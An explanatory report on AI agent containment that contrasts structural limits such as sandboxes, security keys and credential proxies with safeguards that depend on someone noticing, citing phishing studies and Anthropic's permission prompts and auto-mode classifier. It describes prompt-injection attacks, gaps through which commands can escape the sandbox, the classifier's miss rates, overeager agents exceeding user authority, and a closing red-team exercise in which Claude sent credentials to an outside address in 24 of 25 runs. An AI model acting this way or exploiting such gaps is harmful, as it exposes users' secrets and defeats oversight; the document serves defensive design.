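# Removing Human Judgment from Security-Critical Decisions in AI Containment

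## What it means for a safeguard to work without anyone noticing a problem

AI containment means restricting what an AI system can reach and do, so that a mistake, an attack or an unwanted aim of the system's own causes only limited harm. It matters most for agents, which use a language model to run commands, send email, edit files and call other programs as well as to answer questions. Some restrictions on an agent work only if somebody notices a problem in time, while others work even if nobody does.

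Many food processors have a printed warning about the blade, which protects people who read and remember it. They also have a switch under the lid that keeps the motor off until the lid locks into place. The switch works just as well for a tired cook or a child who cannot read.

### Dispositional, detective and structural safeguards

A *dispositional safeguard* lies in a model's training or instructions and makes harm less likely but not impossible. A *detective safeguard* works only if a person or a monitoring program notices something and responds. Examples are the printed warning and an employee who approves each command before an agent runs it. A *structural guarantee* is a limit that hardware, software or physics enforces. It works whether or not anyone notices a problem, as long as its stated assumptions are true. The switch under the lid is one. A sandbox can provide another by isolating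 code in a computing environment that limits which files, networks and programs the code can reach.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) draws nearly the same distinction between training and standing instructions, which shape what an agent tends to do, and the agent's environment, which determines what it can do. Its figures show how effective dispositional safeguards, the first kind, can be. On a benchmark of prompt injection (text that reaches a model as data but works as an instruction), attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single try, and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 tries that adapted to the model's responses. But if a password never enters the sandbox, no number of attempts can steal it from there.

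Protocol Institute's *Constitutional software*, a report on agents inside companies, offers a quick test: if an attacker had taken over the agent completely and directed it to carry out the harmful act, could it still do so? The test is useful but slightly too simple, because the answer often depends on the attacker's time and computing power. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, used the example of a four-letter password. The 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities may be enough to stop somebody typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second can test them all in under half a second. A guarantee that depends on the attacker's resources therefore has to specify which attacker it covers.

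"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", by Saltzer and Schroeder, considered detecting break-ins as a substitute for preventing them, and compared this to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get the papers, but the owner will see the damage and know about the theft. Saltzer and Schroeder found that computer systems rarely relied on this approach, because a break-in usually does no physical damage and a clever intruder can repair the records afterwards.

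### An AI reviewer is still a reviewer

People who approve commands all day tend to stop reading them, which engineers call approval fatigue. One remedy is to have a second AI model review the commands instead. In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default on several plans for Claude Code, its coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the experiment behind the change. A research vendor ran 1,053 paid testers through a coding session and, partway through, swapped one permission prompt for a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while the AI reviewer blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI reviewer's stayed flat. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers guarding a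 real project may do better, but they would have to be much more careful to match the AI reviewer.

The AI reviewer detects dangerous commands far better than the person it replaces, but as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, 11% of them would still have gone through. If misses are independent and an agent under an attacker's control keeps trying, the chance that at least one of three attempts passes is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code can fall back to manual approval by a human, and human reviewers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

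Even with better test scores, the AI reviewer is still a safeguard that can miss attacks. The testing firm Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against three Claude models with the reviewer switched on, and none succeeded. That is an excellent result, but if the attempts were independent, a system with a true failure rate of 0.4% would produce it about one time in twenty. When Apollo Research, a safety lab, built attacks to find the reviewer's weak spots, the reviewer missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% after. Anthropic also designed the reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, but it first has to recognise that a command does this. Anthropic writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

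Programs do the checking in many structural guarantees, so automation alone does not distinguish these from safeguards that have to notice a problem. A classifier, which is a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, must recognise a dangerous action to stop it. A lock only compares a key with its pins, so it stays shut for any key that does not match, including keys nobody had thought of when the locksmith fitted it.

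### Asking first whether the person can leave the task

Ordinary software posed this choice well before AI agents did. The computer scientist Lorrie Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), advised designers to keep people out of security-critical tasks wherever they can, and to support them properly where they cannot. Her procedure has four steps:

1. List every point where the system's security depends on a person.
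2. Look for ways to automate those tasks, fully or in part, for instance with a well-chosen default setting.
3. For the tasks that remain, work out how people are likely to fail.
4. Find ways to prevent those failures, then go round again.

Early antivirus programs asked the user what to do about every virus, while later ones quarantined the file automatically. A designer may reject an automatic method at first because it is imperfect, then return to it after learning that people do the job even worse. This is very nearly what happened with Claude Code's permission prompts.

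Cranor gave several reasons why some tasks stay with people. A person may know that an attachment is unusual for a particular sender, while a program may lack that context. Some policies have too many special cases to write as code, and full automation can be too restrictive, slow or expensive. Some tasks are also physical, such as putting a smartcard in a reader.

For tasks like these, she supplied a checklist for working out whether a person noticed a warning or instruction, understood it, knew what to do, believed that it mattered, and had the means to do it. The right fix depends on which step failed. With password rules, most people understood what was required but could not memorise dozens of random-looking strings. More training does little to solve that problem, but reducing the number of passwords would help.

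Cranor ranks warnings last, and her case study of phishing (fake websites that collect passwords) shows why. In one experiment, 25% of participants said they had not noticed warnings in the browser's toolbar, even after the experimenters told them to look. Warnings that blocked the page until the user chose to go on worked much better, but one user reasoned that a site could not be so bad if the browser offered a way to proceed. Cranor suggested blocking suspected sites with no override if the phishing detector raised few enough false alarms and the danger was serious enough. Browser makers at the time believed they had to keep the override.

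Her second step covers two different repairs, though. Blocking every suspected site removes the user from the decision, but the protection still depends on a program detecting that the site is fake. A login method that did not work on fake sites would protect the user even if no person or program detected the fake.

### Older ideas from computer security

Designers who want the second sort of repair can draw on ideas about fifty years old, such as *least privilege*, which Saltzer and Schroeder defined as giving every program and user only the privileges that the job requires. A calendar assistant, for example, should see only the calendar of the person who asks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from four other countries, gives a hypothetical example of an agent with too much access. A company gives the agent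 write access to the whole file system so that it can install updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. If the agent had been able to write only to the program folders, the log cleanup would have failed even if nobody had found the request suspicious.

*Fail-safe defaults* means refusing everything except what is on an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or actions. If an allowlist leaves out a legitimate website, someone soon complains, but if a blocklist leaves out a malicious one, traffic flows and nothing looks wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred refusal by default because people notice its mistakes. Blocklists do especially badly against attacks written in ordinary language. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns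 against filters that look for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can reword the phrase endlessly.

A system *fails closed* if it refuses an action when a check fails or cannot run. For example, an agent with a spending cap fails closed if it stops when the program that tracks its spending crashes. Protocol Institute contrasts a fuse, which breaks the circuit before damage occurs, with a monthly invoice, which arrives afterward.

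Something has to apply these rules. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed the *reference monitor* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat in the study was a malicious user with legitimate access, which also fairly describes an agent that has taken instructions from an attacker's web page. The monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a table of what that program may do. If the table lists only read access to the salary file for a payroll program, the monitor lets the program read the file but not write to it.

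Anderson required that nobody can tamper with the mechanism, that the system always invokes it, and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, an operating system of the day, failed the second condition. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while doing work on a user's behalf. If the operating system was counted as the monitor, it failed the third condition instead, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Anderson also wrote that a team that tries to break into a system and fails has learned only that the state of the system's security is unknown.

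A safeguard that always applies must keep applying while the agent runs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes systems that check an agent's permissions only once, at start-up, which means an attacker can later exploit an outdated approval.

The monitor's table can take two forms. An access control list belongs to the resource and names who may use it. A *capability* is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants a right to use it, like a cinema ticket. (The word here does not refer to a model's skill.) The choice matters when one program acts for another. The same guidance describes a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker who controls a minor tool in its workflow gets the agent to approve payments, and every identity check passes because the requests do come from the trusted agent. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy.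 If each request had to include a capability for that particular payment, the attacker would have none to send, and the agent would have no standing authority to misuse. David C considers language models "inherently confusable" because they have no firm boundary between instructions and data, and recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions.

Anderson's second condition implies that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. That apparatus, the *trusted computing base*, is all the hardware, software and configuration that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For a sandbox on a laptop, it includes the processor, the isolation software and the settings file that lists which folders the agent may open. If the agent can edit the settings file, it becomes part of the base, and the guarantee depends on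 the agent's good behaviour. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the base small because ordinary users do not try to gain forbidden access, so a flaw that allows it can remain for years unless somebody inspects the code line by line.

### Five questions for any safeguard

These ideas raise five questions, which apply equally to the food processor, a login key, an agent's sandbox and a licence check inside an AI chip.

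1. *What exactly cannot happen?* The motor cannot run while the lid is off. That is much narrower than "nobody gets cut", and an honest guarantee is usually about this narrow.

2. *What enforces it?* A switch in the motor's circuit. If the answer is somebody's judgment, or a classifier's, the safeguard is detective. If the answer is the model's training, it is dispositional.

3. *What must be true for it to hold?* The switch works, and nobody has wedged it down with a spoon. For software the answer starts with the trusted computing base and does not end there. Anderson's reference monitor took for granted that the system had identified its users correctly, that the building and the communication lines were secure, and that the hardware worked.

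4. *Who can grant an exception?* Anyone with a spoon. Saltzer and Schroeder showed how far this question reaches by asking whether a user called O'Hara could get at file X. O'Hara may have no access today but be able to change the permissions, or to change who may change them. Requiring two keys, held by different people, means that deceiving one person is no longer enough. People still decide when to open such a lock, but it stays shut if they are both asleep.

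5. *What harm can still pass through it?* The blade is just as sharp in the sink. An agent with permission to email customers can email them something false, and a sealed program may still leak data through a covert channel, such as the timing of the messages it is allowed to send. Saltzer and Schroeder saw a particular danger in mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat: designers who concentrate on them may come to trust the whole system more than it deserves.

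## Security keys at Google and Cloudflare

A *security key* is a small login device that doesn't work on fake sites. It is usually a USB stick with a button, which the user plugs in and touches to log in. Basic models cost about $20.

Many companies defend against phishing by requiring a second step after the password, such as a six-digit code sent by text message or shown in an app. The code stops an attacker who has only a stolen password, but it does much less against a fake page that immediately forwards whatever the victim types to the real site. The real site accepts the code from whoever enters it, so only the user can notice that the page is fake.

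### How a security key logs someone in

FIDO2 is a family of open standards for these devices, and WebAuthn is the part that covers websites and browsers. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, publishes the current version as *Web Authentication* (2026). WebAuthn relies on public-key cryptography, in which a device generates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key can sign a message, and anyone who has only the public key can check the signature but cannot produce one.

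Registration happens once for each site:

1. The user logs in some other way, and the site sends the browser a random number called a *challenge*.
2. The browser asks the device for a new key pair and supplies the site's domain name, which it checks against the page it actually has open.
3. The user touches the device, which makes a key pair for that domain alone.
4. The device keeps the private key and sends out the public key. The site stores the public key with the user's account.

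A later login looks similar:

1. The site sends a fresh challenge.
2. The browser passes the request to the device, again with the domain name of the page it has open.
3. The device looks for a key pair that belongs to that domain. If it has one and the user touches the button, it signs.
4. The site checks the signature against the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the web address is its own.

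The signature covers both the challenge and the address:

signature = Sign(private key, A ‖ H(C))

C is the browser's record of the challenge and the page's address, and H turns that record into a short fingerprint. A is the device's own data, including a fingerprint of the domain name and a note of whether the user touched the button. The symbol ‖ means that the device joins A and H(C) before signing. Challenges should be at least 16 bytes long, which allows at least 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) of them. A challenge is therefore very unlikely to repeat, so an old signature is useless for a new login.

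Suppose an employee falls for a fake page and types in their password. The attackers enter it on the real site, which sends back a challenge, and they forward that challenge to the employee's browser. But the browser has the fake page open, so it gives the device the fake domain name. The device has no key pair for that domain. If a faulty device signed anyway, the signature would cover the fake address and the real site would reject it. The attackers could get the employee to register a new key pair with the fake page, but the real site would have no record of that public key.

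Engineers call this *origin binding*. The employee never has to compare web addresses, and cannot read the secret out over the phone because they never see it. A more convincing page does not help the attacker, and neither does using a language model to write a flawless message.

### Google's evidence

Google began requiring all employees to use security keys in early 2017, in place of passwords and one-time codes. In July 2018 a spokesperson told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that the company had had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since. This is an impressive record for about eighteen months, since Google had more than 85,000 employees and is an obvious target. But the claim is Google's own, and the company did not give the number of attempts or the number of takeovers under the old system. The statement also doesn't rule out takeovers that nobody noticed.

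Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, studied hijackers' attempts to log in to Google users' accounts between February and May 2018. They counted how often hijackers passed each type of extra check that Google presented. Their data included 300,000 checks presented to bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers who had targeted a particular victim. They counted an attempt as prevented if the hijacker failed the check, skipped it or gave up.

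The table shows the share of attempts that each check prevented, with 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| Extra check | Bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the last login location | 100% ± 28 | 10% ± 2 | too few cases |
| Code by text message | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Code from an app | 100% ± 3 | 94% ± 7 | too few cases |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
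| Security key | 100% ± 25 | 100% ± 28 | 2 of 2 attacks |

The security key's row is perfect, but its margin of 28 points corresponds to only about twelve attempts. If phishers could get past a key 22% of the time, they would still fail twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. Google's *New research* (2019), the company's public summary, adds that no user who relied exclusively on security keys fell for targeted phishing during the investigation, but it does not give the number of such users. Doerfler and colleagues call keys the only complete guarantee against remote password theft. A dozen attempts cannot establish that, so the argument for it has to come from how the keys work.

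The phone prompt did better than the text message, possibly because it shows what kind of device is logging in and from where. Doerfler and colleagues suggest that some victims saw this and refused. If so, the prompt is a detective safeguard. It worked very well against mass phishing, but targeted attackers still got through about one time in ten.

Keys can also be inconvenient. People who had turned on two-step login passed 67% of requests for a security key, compared with 82% of requests for a text-message code. Nearly everyone who tried to use their key succeeded, so most of those who did not pass probably did not have their key with them.

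### The phishing campaign of 2022

In July 2022 the same attackers targeted Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, and Twilio, which sends text messages and calls for other companies. They texted employees at both companies links to copies of their employer's login page.

According to Cloudflare's (2022) timeline, at least 76 employees received the messages within a minute on 20 July. The company used a service to watch for new web domains containing its name, but the attackers had registered theirs less than 40 minutes before the messages arrived, and it had not yet appeared in the published records. Employees began reporting the messages almost immediately, and within about two minutes the security team had confirmed that the site was blocked on company devices. Three people typed in their passwords anyway. The team finished resetting those passwords 47 minutes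 after the first reports.

Cloudflare responded quickly, but the attackers' page forwarded passwords the moment a victim entered them. Cloudflare's logs show that the attackers tried to log in with correct passwords but failed at the security key, which the company required for every application. Cloudflare did not reprimand the three employees.

According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), the attackers used employees' stolen credentials to reach the company's internal administrative tools. The breach affected 209 of Twilio's more than 270,000 customers. The attackers also got into 93 accounts on Authy, Twilio's app for login codes, and added their own devices to them. Twilio learned of the breach on 4 August and last observed unauthorised activity on 9 August. The same attackers had probably broken in briefly in June, after persuading an employee over the phone to give up credentials.

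The damage spread to other companies' logins. Twilio carried text-message codes for some customers of Okta, a company that manages logins for businesses. According to Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine*, Twilio told Okta that the intruders had accessed data relevant to it, and Okta then began moving its messages to another carrier.

Comparing two companies provides limited evidence, especially since Twilio and Cloudflare differed in more than their login devices. Twilio also did not specify what second step its employees had used, though researchers who followed the wider campaign found that its fake pages collected one-time codes as well as passwords. Cloudflare's own logs provide stronger evidence. They show that the attackers obtained three valid passwords through deception, but the key requirement stopped them at the next step.

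### What training achieves

Twilio's first announcement emphasised extra security training. By October it had also given FIDO2 keys to all employees. A large trial suggests that the keys were more useful than the training.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The organisation randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups of just under 4,000 each. Everyone received one fake phishing email in each active month. Control group members who clicked the link saw an ordinary error page, while those in the other four groups were sent to training. The training was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or about the email the person had just fallen for.

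Across the ten emails, the trained groups' failure rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Adjusted for differences between emails and months, their odds of failing were 0.905 times the control group's (95% interval 0.863 to 0.950), so the training probably had some effect. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. The company's separate annual security course had no detectable effect, since people who had just taken it failed about as often as people who had taken it a year earlier.

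One reason is that few people did the training. More than half of the sessions lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later, which could mean the exercise works or that more careful people finish it. Employees who completed several static pages did worse with each additional one. Earlier laboratory studies had found larger benefits, but they used volunteers who sometimes spent 15 minutes on the material.

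The trial measured clicks, and many people who click on a link would never type a password. It also had no group with security keys, so it does not directly compare training with keys. But an attacker usually needs only one victim, so a small improvement per person helps very little. About 4% of the Cloudflare employees who received the messages gave up a password. If 76 people each independently had that chance of doing so, the attackers would get at least one password about 95% of the time. If training cut each person's odds by as much as it cut the odds of clicking in the trial, the figure would fall to about 94%.

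### Where the protection stops

The first of the five questions is what exactly cannot happen. Here, an attacker cannot use a fake page to log in to an account that accepts only registered security keys. This guarantee no longer holds if the site also offers a text-message code to users who have left their key at home, because the attacker can ask for the code instead. Google's system for its ordinary users partly addresses this by refusing to offer a weaker check to someone who has failed a stronger one.

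The browser, the device and the site enforce the limit together, so all of them belong to the trusted computing base. The browser must supply the true domain name, the device must keep its private key secret, and the site must perform its checks. The company must also keep control of its domain and pages, because malicious code on a site's real pages runs under the right address. W3C warns that such code could invalidate "any and all security guarantees" that WebAuthn provides.

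The help desk can often grant exceptions to the security key requirement. People lose keys, and losing the only one registered to an account can lock its owner out. Someone then has to decide whether the caller is really the employee. If an impostor persuades them, the help desk registers the impostor's device, and the system then accepts it as the employee's. This brings back the human judgment that the key removed, when the caller sounds stressed and the help desk worker wants to help.

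W3C recommends registering several devices for each account, so that a spare can replace a lost one without anyone having to exercise discretion. A company can also require two employees to approve a reset, or make the user collect a replacement in person. Each of these measures slows recovery for honest users, which is presumably why many organisations are more lenient.

*Passkeys*, another way around the problem, are WebAuthn credentials that let users log in without first typing a username. A device-bound passkey stays in the hardware that created it. A synced passkey can move between a person's phone, laptop and later replacements, usually through a cloud account. Both types have origin binding, so they resist fake pages equally well. But the private key of a synced passkey exists in several places, and its safety depends on the cloud account and that account's recovery process. When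 a device creates a passkey, it fixes whether the passkey can ever be backed up, and the site can see this setting. Syncing is probably the better choice for a personal shopping account, since people lose phones much more often than attackers break into cloud accounts. That reasoning doesn't carry over to an administrator's account at an AI company, which may give access to model weights.

The fifth question is what harm can still pass through, and the largest is the theft of a login that has already succeeded. After the user logs in, the site gives the browser a *session cookie*, a string that stands in for the login on every later page. Malicious software on the user's computer can copy the cookie, and anyone with the copy can use the account without a password or a key. The attackers in 2022 seem to have wanted this kind of access to users' computers too, since their fake page tried to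 install a remote-control program on the computers of people who completed all its steps, which nobody at Cloudflare did.

Device-bound session credentials, which Google announced for its Chrome browser in 2024, extend the idea of the security key to the session. At login, the browser creates a key pair in the computer's security chip and gives the site the public key. The site then issues short-lived cookies, and the browser must sign a new challenge to get each new one, so a stolen cookie soon stops working. The scheme helps only where both the browser and the site support it, and an intruder who stays on the computer can keep using the session from there.

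### Keys for people and keys for agents

Suppose an attacker's web page uses prompt injection to take control of an AI agent running on an employee's laptop. The agent can find the employee's password in a file and open the company's login page, but it cannot press the button on the security key. In WebAuthn, the button press is a *test of user presence*. When the test requires a physical device, it stops software from logging in alone, however capable the software is.

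The test is only as reliable as the registration, though. WebAuthn allows a program to act as the device, and it includes virtual devices for testing websites, which a developer can set to approve every consent request. If an agent could register such a program, the site would receive a record of a touch that never happened. To prevent this, a site can demand *attestation* at registration, a signed statement from the device about its make and model, and accept only hardware it trusts. It should also require a touch on an existing key before anyone adds a new one. Otherwise an agent working in an open session could give itself permanent access.

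Even a real touch proves very little about what the person wanted. Most security keys have no screen, so the user relies on the computer to show what the touch is for. A hijacked agent that controls the computer could start one login while the user expects another. More often it will not need to, because people who use browser agents commonly log in first and then hand over the browser, and the agent can then do everything the session allows.

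A site can require a fresh touch of the security key before each payment or deletion. This stops an agent from taking those actions while its owner is asleep. When the owner is awake, the touch is another permission prompt and is subject to the same approval fatigue.

Many agents have to work with nobody present, for example to check a company's servers overnight. WebAuthn logins always require some user interaction, so these agents need another way to log in. Software commonly identifies itself with an API key, essentially a long password that a program sends with each request. Anyone who copies an API key can use it from any computer until somebody cancels it.

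A hardware-bound credential can't be copied, because a security chip in the server holds the private key and signs requests without ever releasing it. An attacker who takes over the server can still have the chip sign whatever they like, but only while they control the machine. Disconnecting the server ends their use of the credential, whereas a copied API key would keep working.

This makes the hardware-bound credential a structural guarantee against copying but not against misuse. How much it reduces the harm depends on how long the intruder stays, which depends on somebody noticing. Companies can reduce the remaining exposure before anyone notices the intruder by giving each agent its own identity, so that cancelling one does not stop the others, and applying least privilege to each. They can also hold the credential outside the agent's sandbox, where a separate program uses it only for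 approved requests. Chipmakers can also build identity keys into AI chips to show which chip is answering a query about its location.

None of this settles whether an action is a good idea. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's example of a hijacked purchasing agent, a private key in the best available hardware would still have signed the agent's payments. To stop those payments, the company would have needed a limit on whom the agent could pay and how much, enforced by something the agent could not change.

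## Anthropic's move from permission prompts to sandboxes

Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer, and Anthropic at first relied on the developer to supervise it. The agent could read files freely, but it had to ask before changing a file, running a command or opening a network connection. This seemed reasonable because most users were programmers, who could read a command and judge what it would do.

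Approval fatigue set in within weeks. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of permission requests, and in August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Users rejected only 3% of individual requests, compared with 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting a task. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands from a coding agent are harmless. About 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

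*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. A reviewer can read five requests a day carefully, but one who gets five hundred will probably be clicking "approve" without reading carefully by the three-hundredth. On this view, requiring approval for more actions can lead reviewers to catch fewer dangerous ones.

Careful reading doesn't always help either. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and recompiles a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it might remove only files that the computer can regenerate in one project, but the source code and its whole history in another. The permission prompt shows the same text in both cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user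 review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the command would do to the files.

### What the operating system enforces

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for the commands that Claude Code runs. The sandbox uses the isolation features Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The operating system restricts the rights of each command and of any program it starts. By default, these programs can write only to the project's folder (the workspace) and a folder for temporary files. They can reach the network only through a *proxy*, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each requested domain against an allowlist, which is initially empty.

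With sandboxing, most commands can run without a prompt. In Anthropic's internal testing, the number of prompts fell by 84%.

The sandbox stops the command from deleting anything outside the permitted folders, whatever "clean" means in a particular project. The command can still destroy the source code inside the workspace.

The file limits and the network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could read a developer's login keys and send them out over the network. Without file limits, it could plant a command in a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox, with full network access. For the same reason, sandboxed commands cannot write to Claude Code's settings files, even when these are in the workspace.

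Whether this amounts to a structural guarantee depends on the settings. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, the sandbox is off by default. If it can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and the user, a classifier or nobody reviews the retry, depending on the mode. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues more generally that automatic approval inside a sandbox works only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

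A company can close these gaps for all its developers. One setting turns the sandbox on, another makes Claude Code quit if the sandbox cannot start, and a third forbids retrying commands outside the sandbox. The first setting is unreliable without the second, because commands would run unsandboxed whenever the sandbox failed to start. Even with all three, the sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules.

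Claude Code also sometimes failed to meet Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the check. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings as it started up, and those settings could contain commands. It now waits for the user's answer before reading them.

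### Three designs for different users

Anthropic built two other products with different limits. Claude.ai, its chat service, can write and run code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. A container is an isolated environment that normally shares the operating system's core, the *kernel*, with other programs on the machine. Anthropic adds gVisor, a layer that handles the code's requests to the kernel. Claude Cowork does office work in folders the user selects. Its first version ran inside a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own kernel and files.

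| | claude.ai | Claude Code with the sandbox on | Cowork, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What code can reach | Files in a temporary container on a server | Writes in the workspace, reads across most of the computer, approved domains | Folders the user selects, approved domains |
| What enforces the limit | gVisor and the server's own isolation | The user's operating system and a proxy | The virtual machine and a proxy |
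| Who can grant an exception | Anthropic, or an organisation's administrators for network access | The user, a classifier or a standing rule, unless administrators forbid it | Nobody during a task; users choose folders and administrators set limits beforehand |
| What the user must understand | Nothing about the code | Shell commands | Which folders they are sharing |

Cowork's users are less likely to be programmers, so Anthropic did not want them to judge commands at all. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides which commands run inside it, and a tired user or persuasive injected text can get that program to run a command outside the sandbox. Cowork's first version had no such program, and even the *agent loop*, the software that sends text to the model and carries out its replies, ran inside the virtual machine.

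Users still chose what to share, but only once, before the work began. They could share a folder as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without permission to delete. A user who picks the wrong folder exposes everything in it, but choosing a folder is much easier than judging whether a line of code is safe.

### Credentials that stay outside the sandbox

An agent often needs to log in somewhere, for example to upload code to GitHub, a service that stores software projects. If its password or access token is inside the sandbox, every program that the agent runs there may be able to read it. Claude Code's web version, which runs on Anthropic's servers, handles the upload differently:

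1. The program in the sandbox sends its request with a stand-in credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy.
2. The proxy, which is outside the sandbox, checks the stand-in and the request. For instance, it checks that the upload goes only to the agreed branch, or working copy, of the project.
3. The proxy attaches the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub.

An attacker who controls everything in the sandbox can print every file and variable there without finding the real credential. This holds only if the proxy works and never sends the credential back, and nobody has left another copy inside.

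The second assumption fails easily on a developer's laptop. By default, commands in Anthropic's local sandbox can read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials. The sandbox can also give commands a placeholder in place of a credential and swap in the real value at the proxy, but only for credentials that somebody has listed, and it has no built-in list.

Microsoft applies the same idea more strictly in its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. Programs in the agent's sandbox receive a handle, close to a capability in the security sense, that is valid for one call, one destination and one operation. For example, a handle for uploading to one project cannot be used for another.

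Like the hardware-bound credentials in the previous section, these arrangements prevent copying but still allow some misuse, because a hijacked agent can ask the proxy to do anything the proxy permits. Secrets can also reach the agent as ordinary data. During one investigation, Microsoft's agent found a customer's credential in a code repository, repeated it in its report, and stored a copy in its memory with a reminder to leave it alone. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it. This is a detective safeguard, since the filter can only remove secrets it recognises.

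### A classifier in place of the person

Some work cannot stay inside a tight sandbox, because it needs the network or other parts of the computer. Anthropic's alternative to prompts for such work is auto mode, the AI reviewer described earlier, which replaces one judgment with another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the reviewer reaches its decisions:

1. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without review.
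2. Everything else goes to a fast filter, which gives a yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter objects, the model looks at the same action again, reasons about it at length, and makes the final decision.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the reviewer. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, because those may contain injected instructions.

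Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, which would have been frustrating to work with. The second look cut this false-alarm rate to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions that the system missed from 6.6% to 17%. Both miss rates come from just 52 real cases in which an agent had been overeager, meaning that it went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate with the second look could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

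In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every rewording did more harm than good. It wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

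*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 prompts that made the user's aim clear but left the exact target or the risk vague. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority, or 81%. Some of these were file edits that never went to the reviewer, but the reviewer also missed about 70% of the unauthorised actions that did reach it. These prompts were much harder than everyday work, so the result is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, but it suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly people write their requests.

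Adding a person behind the classifier would have helped very little in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. The classifier caught 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed.

Giving a reviewer better evidence may help more than getting a second opinion. Wu and colleagues built a system that takes a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the command with the network off, and shows an AI reviewer what the command did. If the reviewer objects, the system restores the snapshot. Of the tasks that hid the harm inside an innocent-looking tool, 7.8% ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for each of the six existing systems they tested. The decision still rests on a classifier's judgment, and the method works only for effects that a computer can undo, so it could not take back an email.

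### When the user passes on the attack

Auto mode and the model's training both rely on what the user wants. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher ran an internal exercise to test what happens when an attacker deceives the user. The researcher emailed an employee a prompt with a friendly request to run it. Most of the prompt described ordinary setup work, but one step had Claude read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

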